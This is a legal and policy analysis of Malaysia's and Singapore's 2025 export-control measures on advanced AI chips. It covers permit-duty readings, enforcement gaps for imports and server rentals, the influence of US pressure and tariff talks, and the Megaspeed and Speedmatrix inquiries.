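The RM20 million fine was worth about US$4.7 million at the July 2025 exchange rate, enough to buy a little over 40 servers at the average value in Singapore's November 2026 charges. A company moving hundreds of servers could treat the fine as a business cost. Prison terms and the loss of the goods are probably stronger deterrents. The bill gave officers the power to search vehicles, seize goods and recall a ship or aircraft that had already left Malaysia. It also applied to offences committed abroad.

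### Does every export need a permit?

The ministry has described the rule in three ways.

| Document | Chips | When the trader must act |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | High-performance chips of US origin | Every export, transshipment and transit needs a permit |
| Directive | Chips of any origin that meet the performance tests | The trader must give notice if it knows of, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, a restricted activity |
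| Industry guideline | Chips of any origin that meet the tests, or might | The trader must always send an assessment form, and needs a permit if the secretariat asks for one |

The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim favours the narrow reading in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). It concludes from the plain wording of the directive and section 12 that an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction does not have to give notice, but adds that the ministry might still demand notice in every case. Baker McKenzie also treats a possible weapons link as necessary for the directive to apply.

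A reasonable argument supports the broader reading. Section 12 also applies when the authorities have informed a person that an item may be used for a restricted activity. The ministry opens the directive by notifying all exporters and freight forwarders of controls on AI chips "that may be used in a restricted activity". The ministry could argue that this notice informed everyone, so nobody can rely on a lack of suspicion. Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in July 2026 fits this view, since it describes the measure as non-automatic export licensing, which means officials can refuse a licence.

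But the paragraph of the directive that creates the duty mentions only knowledge and suspicion. It also covers chips only if they are "intended or likely" to serve a restricted activity, whereas section 12 of the Act covers chips that may serve one. The copy on the ministry's website, labelled as updated on 8 December 2025, still contains the "intended or likely" test.

The ministry has written an unconditional permit rule when it wanted one. In MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025), issued four weeks after the AI chip directive, the ministry "informs" traders that isocyanates, industrial chemicals that can also be used in missile or nuclear programmes, may be used in a restricted activity. It requires a permit from anyone who exports them. The AI chip directive instead follows the wording of a December 2024 directive on ball bearings, reproduced in MITI's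 *Announcements* (2025). Both depend on what the exporter knows or suspects.

The narrow reading is therefore legally stronger, but the guideline may matter more in practice. A cautious company will send the form for every qualifying shipment and let the secretariat decide. A company that sends nothing will be harder to prosecute because it can argue that it never had a duty to give notice, so the rule probably works best on the companies least likely to smuggle.

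### Applying a weapons provision to AI training

Malaysia passed the Strategic Trade Act after a 2004 United Nations Security Council resolution called on states to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. A catch-all section suits that purpose because no list can name every useful part. For example, if a factory orders ball bearings for a missile programme, the seller may be able to tell from the customer or the specifications that something is wrong.

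AI servers are harder to judge because the same server can train a chatbot or simulate a missile's flight, and the order would look the same. A Malaysian company that sells servers to a Chinese internet company for training a language model has no obvious reason to suspect a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. Baker McKenzie says it is not yet clear how closely the ministry will scrutinise sales to Chinese technology companies for AI. US controls are meant to stop these sales, and under US rules a licence requirement can apply without evidence of a weapons link.

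The definition's wording on transactions could extend the rule somewhat. If a buyer also develops missiles that carry nuclear weapons, selling servers to it might count as a restricted activity even if it wants them for customer service. But the seller would still need to know or suspect that the buyer develops such missiles. It is also unclear whether a missile programme in one part of a large corporate group would affect sales to the rest of the group.

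The rule also leaves a gap for ordinary military use. In the guideline, the ministry says the directive is meant to control chips with "potential military or WMD applications", and applicants must state on its form whether the end user is a military or defence body. Section 12 is narrower because it requires a link to weapons of mass destruction. Training a model to steer drones or analyse surveillance images would help an army but would not by itself support such a weapon. Officials might examine a military buyer more closely, but the buyer's military status would not settle whether section 12 applies.

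The ministry's announcement describes section 12 too broadly, as applying when an exporter suspects that an item will be "misused, or used for a restricted activity". Clause 12 of the bill does not contain the word "misused". That word would make the section fit chip smuggling much better if misuse included breaking American export law.

### A sale of used servers

Suppose a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, replaces its equipment in 2026 and agrees to sell 40 used servers, each with eight H100 chips, to a trading company in Hong Kong. The buyer writes that it will rent the computing power to software companies.

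The data centre would first check the specifications. The H100's TPP is far above 4,800, so each server falls under code 4U090. The directive has no exemption for second-hand equipment.

On the narrow reading, the company does not have to tell the ministry, because nothing suggests a weapons programme. Under the guideline it should fill in the assessment form anyway, and its lawyers would probably advise the same. It must email the form at least 30 days before the servers leave, giving the chip model and quantity, the end user's name and address, the intended use, the route and the final destination. It must also state whether anyone has sanctioned the end user and whether the country of origin has authorised the re-export.

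The sale would probably stop there. US controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the data centre would need a US re-export licence. Without one, it would have to tick "no" on the form and could not complete a permit application. If it shipped the servers anyway, it would risk US penalties whatever Malaysia did.

If the buyer were in Japan, the sale would be easier. The secretariat would review the form and say by email whether the data centre needed a permit. If so, the data centre would apply with a statement from the buyer about the end use and mark the goods as controlled on its customs export declaration. Customs officers can make spot checks and ask for specifications. But according to the ministry's FAQ, customs will let an export proceed while officials are still evaluating whether the goods are strategic, so the servers may already be abroad if officials later decide that the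 shipment needed a permit.

A dishonest seller could skip the form. If it also described the servers to customs as office computers, prosecutors could pursue the false declaration, which would probably be easier than proving a weapons link. If it described them truthfully, prosecutors would have to show that the seller had reason to suspect a restricted activity. The guideline lists warning signs, including shell companies, large orders from new or unknown buyers, and goods sent to free zones with no clear onward destination. But these are signs of diversion in general, so a shell company in Hong Kong may give the seller good reason to suspect that the servers are going to Shenzhen without giving it good reason to suspect that they are going to a missile laboratory.

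### What the rule leaves free

The Act does not require a licence to import AI chips. It covers exports, transshipment, transit and brokering, and according to the ministry's FAQ, the secretariat has no authority to issue import permits. Importers may still have obligations under customs law, but they do not have to tell the secretariat how many AI servers they import or who will use them.

This makes illegal exports harder to detect. If the secretariat had a record of every H100 server that entered the country, inspectors could count the servers in a data centre and compare the count with the record. Customs records are a poor substitute because the tariff codes on import declarations do not correspond to export-control codes. By December 2026 the government was asking Washington for the names of importers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia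 chips* (2026).

The permit rule also doesn't cover sales within Malaysia. The data centre in Johor could sell its 40 servers to a company in Kuala Lumpur without sending a form. If that company later exported them, it would have to notify the authorities. US law may treat the domestic sale as an in-country transfer that needs a licence, but the Malaysian directive has no such requirement.

The rule also does not appear to cover a trader in Kuala Lumpur who arranges a sale from Singapore to China if the servers never enter Malaysia. The Act regulates such brokering only for goods on the Strategic Items List, and the rule covers most AI chips as unlisted items. The rule does not apply to renting servers in a Malaysian data centre to a foreign company either, because no hardware moves.

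### Are the chips on the Strategic Items List yet?

Adding the chips to the Strategic Items List would settle most of the uncertainty, because Section 9 of the Act requires a permit for every export, transshipment or transit of a listed item, no matter what the exporter suspects. Listing them would also bring brokers under the Act, at least when they know or suspect that the chips are meant for a restricted activity.

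In July 2025 the ministry presented the directive as a way to close regulatory gaps while it reviewed whether to add US-origin AI chips to the list of strategic items. That list had last changed on 2 June 2025, and as of April 2026, MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* showed no later amendment. Malaysia still called the chips "unlisted strategic goods" in its WTO notification of 17 July 2026 (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026), so the stopgap was still in place a year after it was announced.

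The ministry has not explained the delay. The minister can add an item simply by publishing an order in the Gazette, the government's official journal, so the difficulty may be political. Malaysia's list reflects international export-control regimes and Security Council resolutions, and the American chip thresholds come from neither. Listing the chips would mean writing another country's unilateral control into Malaysia's permanent law. The directive has some of the same effect and is easier to withdraw.

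The ministry has also proposed changing the Act so that it can update the list without a Gazette order. According to Baker McKenzie's client note *Malaysia*, the proposals would also give officers stronger powers to inspect goods, documents and digital data when checking whether an item is strategic or unlisted. The ministry consulted companies in January 2025 and hoped to bring the changes into force on 1 January 2026. It is unclear whether parliament has passed them.

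### The enforcement record

Malaysian police opened an investigation in April 2025, before the directive existed. They were responding to US allegations that people were illicitly buying AI chips and diverting them through Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said in November 2026 that the police were examining whether smugglers had used Malaysia as a transit hub or worked through local proxy companies. MITI leads the effort, which also involves the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and customs.

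After 19 months, Saifuddin announced no findings. He called the investigation "very complex" and said the police had kept MITI informed of their progress.

The police are investigating under the Strategic Trade Act, which could make older shipments difficult to prosecute. Before July 2025, Section 12 already required exporters of unlisted goods to give notice if they suspected a weapons link, but they had no list of AI chips to check and no assessment form to send. For a 2024 shipment, investigators would need evidence of that link, proof that the servers matched an entry on the Strategic Items List, or a different offence such as a false customs declaration.

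On 13 November 2026, the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed of Singapore and its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, had re-exported chips they had imported. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) also reports that the ministry said it had never cleared either company. The Act does not control imports, so importing the chips without clearance would not by itself violate it.

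Five days later the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, also discussed the alleged re-exports (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). His deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, then told parliament about a broader review, which will examine whether chips that entered or passed through Malaysia were re-exported and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

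To explain the rule, the ministry held an online briefing in August 2025 and a 40-place workshop for freight forwarders and chip companies that October, together with a US State Department programme on export controls. In the invitation, it warned forwarders that the directive made them legally liable for compliance.

Neither the ministry nor the police appear to have published figures on AI chip permits granted or refused, and there are no public reports of seizures or charges under the directive. The ministry has previously released totals for the whole Act. By November 2017, it had issued 16,154 permits, and 550 companies had registered. Similar figures for AI chips would show whether exporters are submitting the forms and whether the secretariat refuses any permits.

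## What pushed the two governments to act?

Malaysia probably introduced its permit rule when it did because of American pressure. It announced the rule ten days after news that Washington planned to restrict sales of AI chips to Malaysia. Singapore's motives are harder to judge. Its police carried out their raids four weeks after two American lawmakers proposed strict licensing for countries like Singapore, but the government says an anonymous tip started the investigation and has not said when the tip arrived. Both governments also had their own reasons to act, since they want a steady supply of American chips and a reputation for clean trade.

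| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| 29 January | Two US lawmakers propose strict licensing for countries like Singapore |
| 31 January | News organisations report a US investigation into whether DeepSeek obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore |
| 26–27 February | Singapore police carry out raids, and prosecutors charge three men with fraud |
| 3 March | Singapore discloses that the servers went to Malaysia |
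| April | President Trump orders tariffs on many countries; Malaysian police open an investigation into chip diversion |
| 4 July | Bloomberg reports a draft US rule restricting AI chips for Malaysia and Thailand |
| 7 July | Trump announces a 25% tariff on Malaysian goods from 1 August |
| 14 July | Malaysia announces its permit rule |
| 26 October | Malaysia and the United States sign a trade agreement |

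### DeepSeek and the letter from Congress

DeepSeek's R1 matched comparable American models in some respects, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Probing If DeepSeek Got Nvidia Chips From Firms in Singapore* (2025), and the company advertised the model's low cost. AsiaOne puts the fall in American technology stocks at about US$1 trillion. People in Washington wanted to know whether DeepSeek had used chips it could buy legally or smuggled ones.

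On 29 January 2025, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the chairman and senior Democrat of the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser. They said that DeepSeek had made extensive use of Nvidia's H800 and H20 chips, both of which were legal to sell to China when Nvidia introduced them (House China Select Committee, 2025). They asked Waltz to consider restricting the H20 and keeping DeepSeek's models out of most government work.

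The lawmakers also wanted stronger controls on shipments through countries with a high risk of diversion, using Singapore as their example. They wrote that such countries should face "strict licensing requirements" unless willing to crack down on Chinese transshipment. As evidence, they cited the 22% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue billed to Singapore, which is a poor guide to diversion. They did not identify a suspicious shipment or accuse any Singapore company.

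The threat was serious even though the evidence was thin. The Diffusion Rule, then two weeks old, was already due to cap Singapore's chip imports from May. Trump had just ordered a review of export controls, and the lawmakers were asking Waltz to include their proposal in it. Their wording also showed Singapore that it could avoid a licensing requirement by taking visible action against diversion.

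Within two days, news organisations reported that US officials had begun to investigate. The Diplomat's *Is China's DeepSeek Using Smuggled AI Chips From Singapore?* (2025) summarises the reports. A source told Reuters that the Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips. Bloomberg reported that White House and FBI officials were trying to find out whether DeepSeek had used intermediaries in Singapore.

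### What Singapore says about its motives

Singapore's first response was defensive. In its statement of 1 February, the Ministry of Trade and Industry repeated Nvidia's assurance that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. The ministry said it expected American companies to obey US export controls, and that Singapore's customs and police would keep working with their American counterparts. The statement did not mention an investigation into servers.

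On 18 February Tan See Leng told parliament that it was in the national interest "to secure access to leading-edge technology" and to protect the integrity of the business environment. Police carried out the raids eight days later.

If Shanmugam was right that the United States neither supplied the tip nor asked for the investigation, Washington could still have influenced the case indirectly. The person who sent the tip may have been reacting to the news about DeepSeek, and the police may have taken a tip about AI servers more seriously in February 2025 than they would have a year earlier.

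The date of the tip would help to show whether the investigation began before the lawmakers' letter. At his press conference on 3 March, Shanmugam said only that there had been "some investigations" before the raids. A Reuters reporter said there that the police had raided 22 locations. An operation of that size takes preparation, but the four weeks between the letter and the raids might have been enough, so the size of the raids does not show that the investigation began earlier.

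The alleged fraud had been going on for about 15 months before the first charges. The police may have acted only after receiving a detailed tip, because a lie on a private order form is hard to detect from outside. Sudden American interest could also explain the timing.

At the press conference, Shanmugam gave his own motive for acting, saying it was in Singapore's interest to protect its business environment and reputation, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs transcript. When a Wall Street Journal reporter asked how Singapore was trying to clear its name after the criticism from the House of Representatives, he replied that Singapore had begun the investigation itself and that the charges were "pretty serious". He also pointed out that the servers had gone to a country other than China.

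Whatever had started the case, he was therefore using it to answer the lawmakers. This makes it hard to separate Singapore's concern for its reputation from its response to pressure. Singapore needed companies to trust it as a place to do business and American officials to trust it with chips.

### Malaysia and the draft US rule

Shanmugam drew Malaysia into the affair at a press conference, where he showed reporters a map of the servers' route and said that only Malaysia could find out where they had gone next. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips*, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said investigators had found no evidence that the servers had reached the Malaysian data centre that had supposedly bought them. If they never reached it, they had either gone elsewhere in Malaysia or left the country.

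The disclosure probably contributed to the decision to investigate, although the police have cited American allegations as their reason. It does not explain why the permit rule came more than four months later.

The draft US rule fits the date much better. On 4 July, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department planned to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand because it suspected that smugglers were using both countries to supply China. Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025) gives the terms, which came from unnamed people familiar with the draft:

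- Sellers would need a US licence to ship AI chips to either country.
- Companies with headquarters in the United States or a few dozen friendly countries could keep shipping without a licence for a few months.
- Some exemptions would protect supply chains, because many chip companies use factories in Southeast Asia for packaging, the step that encases a chip for use in a device.
- The department would formally withdraw the Diffusion Rule at the same time, but keep the licensing requirements it had imposed on more than 40 other countries in 2023.

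The permit rule was a fitting response to the American fear behind this draft, which was that chips would enter Malaysia and then leave for China. The draft would have controlled chips entering Malaysia, which could delay every data centre in the country. Malaysia's rule controlled exports instead, and most legitimate data centres have little reason to send their chips abroad. Baker Botts also saw the rule as a way to reduce the risk that others would perceive Malaysia as a transshipment hub.

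Officials may have begun work on the new control before the news broke, since ten days is not much time to prepare one. They already knew of the American concern. Bloomberg had asked the trade ministry about possible curbs aimed at smuggling, and the ministry had replied that technology companies needed clear and consistent policies. Malaysian officials had also promised, under pressure from Washington, to examine chip imports closely. But the ministry could have written the directive after the news broke, because it borrowed the thresholds and much of the wording.

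The US government did not issue the draft rule in 2025. A licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries came only in November 2026, as The Star's *US to impose new export licence requirements on advanced chips to Malaysia* (2026) reports. Malaysia's permit rule may have helped delay the requirement, but so may the wider American dispute over what should replace the Diffusion Rule.

### The tariff talks

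Malaysia was also negotiating tariffs with the United States that summer. On 7 July, Trump announced a 25% rate, which left the Malaysian government just over three weeks to seek a lower one. It announced the permit rule within a week. The two countries eventually settled on 19%.

Malaysia's trade with the United States was at stake. The US is Malaysia's third-largest trading partner and a major market for its electronics, palm oil and rubber, according to MITI, the trade ministry. MITI's *Sovereignty Maintained, Due Process Observed in Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* (2025) later described the resulting trade agreement as a way to protect jobs and exports from unilateral US tariffs.

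The tariff threat and the draft chip rule came only three days apart, so timing alone cannot show how much each influenced Malaysia. The content of Malaysia's measure points to the chip rule, because a government seeking lower tariffs had no particular need to regulate AI chips. It could have offered other concessions, such as lower duties on American cars or larger purchases of American goods. Still, a chip permit could have served both purposes. By October, Malaysia and the United States were covering tariffs and export controls in the same agreement, and their negotiators may already have linked the two issues in July.

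### Data centres that need American chips

Malaysia had a growing industry to protect. Approved data-centre investment rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 (0.4% of all approved investment) to RM95.8 billion, or about US$23 billion, in the first half of 2026 (43.9%), according to Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Companies will not necessarily spend all of the approved money.

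The boom had already begun by July 2025, though the 2026 figure is too late to show what ministers were thinking then. Oracle and other companies were investing heavily in Malaysian data centres, and trade data showed a surge in chip shipments to the country in the months before the draft rule. Those shipments gave Malaysia more to lose from a US licence requirement and made Washington more suspicious.

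Malaysia's data-centre industry depends on American chips. In November 2026, with new US controls expected, banks stopped work on about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in the country, banking executives told Teoh. They expected delays of up to six months. One investment banker said data-centre companies still saw more demand than they could meet, but that without GPUs "you can't even offer any compute".

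This dependence gave Malaysia an economic reason of its own to stop smuggling. A smuggler who sends a few hundred servers to China makes a profit but exposes every data centre in Malaysia to the risk of US restrictions. Malaysia has this motive only because the United States can cut off the supply.

### The promise in the 2025 trade agreement

Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It came three months after the permit rule and so cannot have caused it, but it is good evidence of what Malaysia was willing to promise. The text is available as The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Under Article 5.2, Malaysia would have to do the following:

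- align with "all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", and ensure that Malaysian companies do not undermine them or step in to supply what American companies cannot
- cooperate with the United States to restrict Malaysians' dealings with parties on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods, and on Treasury Department sanctions lists
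- explore ways to screen foreign investment for national security risks

In return, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it applies its own export controls. It did not promise Malaysia an exemption or easier licences.

Singapore's ministers have consistently said that their country has no duty to enforce unilateral controls, so Malaysia's promise to align with all of them was a much larger concession. The promise also went well beyond the permit rule. To keep it, Malaysia would probably have to require a permit for every advanced chip export, whether or not the exporter suspects a weapons link. The phrase "in force" is ambiguous, and if it includes controls that the United States adopts after signing, Malaysia would also have to align with the November 2026 rule on remote access.

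But the agreement is not in force. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. In January 2026 Anwar said that Malaysia was still negotiating and wanted clear written assurances, according to The Star's *ART only comes into force after Malaysia, US exchange notices, says MITI* (2026).

A month later, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia had accepted the agreement largely to limit those tariffs. Johari Abdul Ghani, who had succeeded Zafrul as trade minister, called the agreement "null and void" in March, as The Star's *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reports.

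The government has since treated the agreement as unsettled. In June it asked a court to throw out a challenge to the deal by five opposition members of parliament (The Star, *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal*, 2026). In July Johari said he would consult members of parliament before the government decided whether to ratify the deal (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

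Johari now relies on the agreement in a new round of tariff talks. The United States has proposed tariffs on 14 economies over excess industrial capacity, and Malaysia has until the first quarter of 2027 to argue its case, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). On 1 December he told parliament that an 18% tariff added to the existing 10% would bring the total to 28%, above the 19% ceiling he says Washington accepted (Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026)). His legal position is weak even if Malaysia ratifies the agreement, because Article 7.4 allows either country to impose additional tariffs against unfair trade practices.

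Malaysia has no treaty duty to follow American export controls, but it has a strong reason to look cooperative. In late November 2026 Fahmi Fadzil, the government's spokesman, said that Malaysian companies had instructions not to deal with entities on US blacklists. This resembles the second promise in Article 5.2. According to The Star's *M'sian companies told not to deal with entities blacklisted by US* (2026), the aim was to spare companies complications in their business and trade.

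### Keeping Chinese customers

Both governments also wanted to keep Chinese business, which gave them a reason to limit their actions. Shanmugam warned against evading other countries' export controls, but in the same statement he named China among the places whose companies were welcome in Singapore. Fraud charges suited this position because Singapore could tell Beijing that it was punishing lies and not enforcing an American embargo.

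Malaysia depends more visibly on Chinese demand. Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The permit rule did not restrict that business.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari, has continued to court China while negotiating with Washington. In November 2026 he said in Shenzhen that Malaysia wanted the United States to clarify its new chip restrictions, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Eight days later he discussed US tariffs with reporters at an event for the Chinese carmaker BYD's Malaysian assembly plant.

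### Pressure or self-interest?

These explanations overlap, because pressure works by changing what is in a government's interest. If Washington threatens to restrict Malaysia's access to chips, stopping smugglers becomes good economic policy for Malaysia. The explanations differ on what would have happened without the threat.

Malaysia would probably not have introduced a permit rule for AI chips in July 2025 without US pressure. Its main steps have closely followed American ones. Police opened their investigation after US allegations, the trade ministry announced the permit rule after the draft US rule, and the government began a wider review of past shipments just as the November 2026 US rule arrived. Between the permit rule and that review, the ministry did not add the chips to the Strategic Items List. On 1 December 2026, Johari was still describing enforcement as something Washington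 wanted. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked in parliament "How do they expect us to enforce" when Malaysia lacked records of who was importing the chips.

The best evidence for the other view is that Malaysia was already modernising its export controls. It had used the same catch-all section for ball bearings in December 2024 and consulted companies about changes to the Strategic Trade Act in January 2025, before Singapore's disclosure and the draft rule. The ministry might have turned to AI chips eventually, but that would not explain why it did so in mid-July.

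The case that Singapore acted independently is stronger. Its prosecutors were still adding charges in 2026, more than a year after the lawmakers' letter, and it could have done less if it wanted only to impress Washington. Singapore also has its own interest in punishing buyers who lie to suppliers, since a trading hub loses business if suppliers cannot trust its companies. However, the raids came when Singapore badly needed to show that it was acting, and it had brought no similar case during the 15 months of the alleged fraud.

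American pressure seems to explain when the two governments acted better than it explains the measures they chose. Singapore punished deception, which hurts its standing as a trading centre, and Malaysia required permits for exports but not for imports or rentals. If they had simply done what Washington wanted, they would probably have made it an offence to send the chips to China without a US licence. Each government chose a measure that addressed the American complaint with fairly little harm to its own business.

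Better evidence could change this assessment. For Singapore, the most useful record would be the police file showing when the tip arrived and what officers did before 29 January 2025. If they had already opened a serious investigation, the lawmakers' letter could at most have sped it up.

It would also support the government's account if Singapore, without American involvement or any request from Europe, prosecuted a company for deceiving a European supplier about where its goods were going. At the press conference, a Financial Times reporter asked about a Singapore entity that the European Union had sanctioned the previous week, and Shanmugam referred the question to the trade ministry.

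For Malaysia, the dates on early drafts of the directive would be the most useful evidence. A draft from March or April 2025 would suggest that Singapore's disclosure prompted the directive. One from late June or July would point to the US rule, especially if officials had shown the draft to American negotiators before publication. The case for American pressure will also be stronger if the ministry adds the chips to the Strategic Items List only when a tariff deadline or a US licensing decision is close.

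## Do the 2025 measures reach Chinese firms that rent the chips?

The 2025 measures mostly do not reach Chinese firms that rent the chips. A Chinese company that openly rents AI servers in Malaysia breaks neither Singapore's fraud law nor Malaysia's Directive No. 1/2025, because nobody has lied and no server has left the country. Singapore could prosecute a data-centre company that obtained its servers by falsely promising to use them itself, but the crime would be the false promise, regardless of who the tenant was. The United States has required licences for large rentals to Chinese companies since November 2026. Singapore and Malaysia do not appear to have an equivalent rule.

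### One thousand servers in Johor

Suppose a data-centre company in Johor has bought 1,000 AI servers, each with eight H100 chips, from a supplier's office in Singapore. The table shows how the two measures would apply to four things that could happen next.

| What happens | Directive No. 1/2025 | Singapore's fraud law (section 424B) | Act that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company ships the servers to China | Covers the shipment, though the duty to give notice may depend on suspecting a weapons link | Applies only if somebody lied, for example to the supplier | Loading the servers for export |
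| The company openly rents them to a Chinese firm | Does not apply | Does not apply | None |
| The company promises the supplier that it will use them itself, then rents them to a Chinese firm | Does not apply | Can apply if the company already planned to rent them out | The promise to the supplier |
| A Chinese tenant trains a model on them and takes the files home by network or on disk | Does not apply | Does not apply unless somebody lied to obtain the servers | Sending or carrying the files abroad |

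Malaysia's directive targets shipments. Under the country's 2010 bill, loading goods onto a lorry, ship or aircraft to take them out of the country counts as exporting them, so officers can act before the goods reach the border. The directive also has no minimum quantity, so it covers an engineer who flies home from Malaysia with a single H100 in a suitcase as well as a company that ships 1,000 servers.

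The bill recognises only two ways to export something: taking an item out of Malaysia by land, sea or air, or transmitting technology to a destination abroad. Renting is different because the server stays in Johor when a company in Shanghai logs in to it. The assessment form in MITI's guideline has boxes for export, transit and transshipment, and fields for the carrier, port of loading and departure date, none of which would apply to a data centre taking on a new tenant.

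Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, seems to read the law the same way. On 12 November 2026 reporters asked him about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the cloud company Megaspeed, after allegations that it had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He replied that he "cannot see what law" the government could use to investigate the company if it had bought the GPUs for its own use in data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). His remark does not bind a court, but his ministry administers the Strategic Trade Act.

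### A false promise of own use

The best argument that existing law covers renting out the chips is based on what the buyer told its supplier. A buyer's promise to use the chips itself is false under section 424B only if the buyer does not mean it when making it, so it is crucial whether the buyer already planned to rent them out at that time.

A company that told Dell it needed 1,000 servers to train its own models would be lying if it had already signed a lease with a Chinese firm. Another company could tell Dell the same thing truthfully, then rent its servers to that Chinese firm to recover its costs after its project collapsed.

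The second company might still be liable under section 424B, which also covers people who dishonestly hide information that they have a legal duty to disclose. If the sales contract required the buyer to tell Dell before giving anyone else access, prosecutors could argue that its silence in June was fraud. It is unclear whether a term in a private contract creates the kind of legal duty that the section requires. The known charges in the server case allege false statements, so they will not resolve this question.

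The wording of the promise also matters. A cloud company that only called itself the "end user" could dispute what that term means, but a promise not to let any third party use the servers would be much harder to dispute.

Suppliers may not have objected to renting in the early part of the alleged fraud. Li Ming allegedly told Supermicro in November 2023 that his company would keep its servers and lease them to others. If the allegation is true, renting was a respectable cover story. A cloud company that openly says it rents out servers has not deceived its supplier about renting, and it is unlikely to lie about having Chinese customers unless the supplier asks who its customers are.

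Singapore could prosecute even a clear lie only if it had a connection to Singapore. In the example, the company wrote to a supplier's office there, which a court would probably accept as a connection. If the company had bought the servers from a distributor in Kuala Lumpur and told the same lie, Singapore would probably have no case.

Even after a conviction, the Chinese tenant could keep using the servers unless the supplier or a court took them back, because section 424B punishes the person who made the false statement. Singapore has used its law on the benefits of crime against companies that allegedly bought servers obtained by fraud. That precedent fits a tenant less well, because a tenant buys computing time and does not own the servers. Prosecutors might still argue that the rent was a benefit of the fraud.

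Malaysia's directive adds little on rentals. Under it, anyone who "falsely declares such items or circumvents permit requirements" may face enforcement. But a promise to Dell is not a declaration to the ministry, and renting out the chips requires no permit.

### Could renting count as exporting technology?

Strategic trade laws in both countries cover information as well as goods. Malaysia's bill defines technology broadly enough to cover software, technical assistance and any information that helps somebody make or use another item. Sending technology abroad counts as an export. This allows a more inventive argument that a data centre exports technology when it gives a customer in Shanghai the login details, instructions and software needed to operate a rented AI server.

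Singapore's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* contains similar language. It defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use goods, and "use" includes operating them. A person transmits technology by sending it electronically in Singapore, or by making it available on a computer there, so that someone abroad can access it. If the Johor company kept its customer portal on a computer in Singapore, giving the Chinese tenant an account could count as transmitting technology.

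The argument fails at the next step because a permit is required only for technology that a minister has put on an official list. Malaysia has not listed the AI chips themselves, and every code in MITI's directive describes hardware. Some servers may match an existing entry on the Strategic Items List, and technology for them might be listed too. Even then, the Strategic Trade Secretariat's *Intangible Technology Transfer (ITT) Guideline* (2019) gives an example of an exempt transaction in which end users receive technology for using the goods. Providing a password and an operating manual would probably qualify for this exemption.

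Both countries also have catch-all controls for unlisted technology, but these depend on a link to weapons of mass destruction, as the presentation *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls* (2024) explains for Singapore. A data centre that rents servers to a Chinese company that wants to train a shopping assistant has no reason to suspect such a link.

Malaysia's ban on technical assistance comes closer to covering remote access. Clause 10 of the bill forbids anyone, inside or outside Malaysia, to provide technical assistance intended for use in connection with a restricted activity. The ban does not require a shipment or an entry on a list. If a data centre's engineers advised a tenant on simulating a nuclear warhead, they could be committing an offence even if every machine stayed in Johor.

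The definition of technical assistance covers human help, such as instructions, training, working knowledge and consulting. Electricity and processor time do not fit it well. The ban also applies only to assistance linked to weapons of mass destruction, so engineers may help a Chinese tenant speed up the training of an ordinary language model.

The minister could also act against particular Chinese companies, because clause 8 of the bill lets the minister name a foreign company as a prohibited end user. Nobody may then export strategic or unlisted items to that company. The secretariat's 2019 guideline also bars anyone from giving a prohibited end user technical assistance, even for a purpose unrelated to weapons. This ban is broader than clause 10, and a court might not accept it. If a court did, a data centre could not support a named tenant's engineers, though it could perhaps still rent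 machines to the tenant without support.

Malaysia has so far relied on advice to deal with unwanted tenants. In November 2026, after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority was preparing to tell every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve them (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Operators have good commercial reasons to follow this advice, but the advice does not make the rentals illegal.

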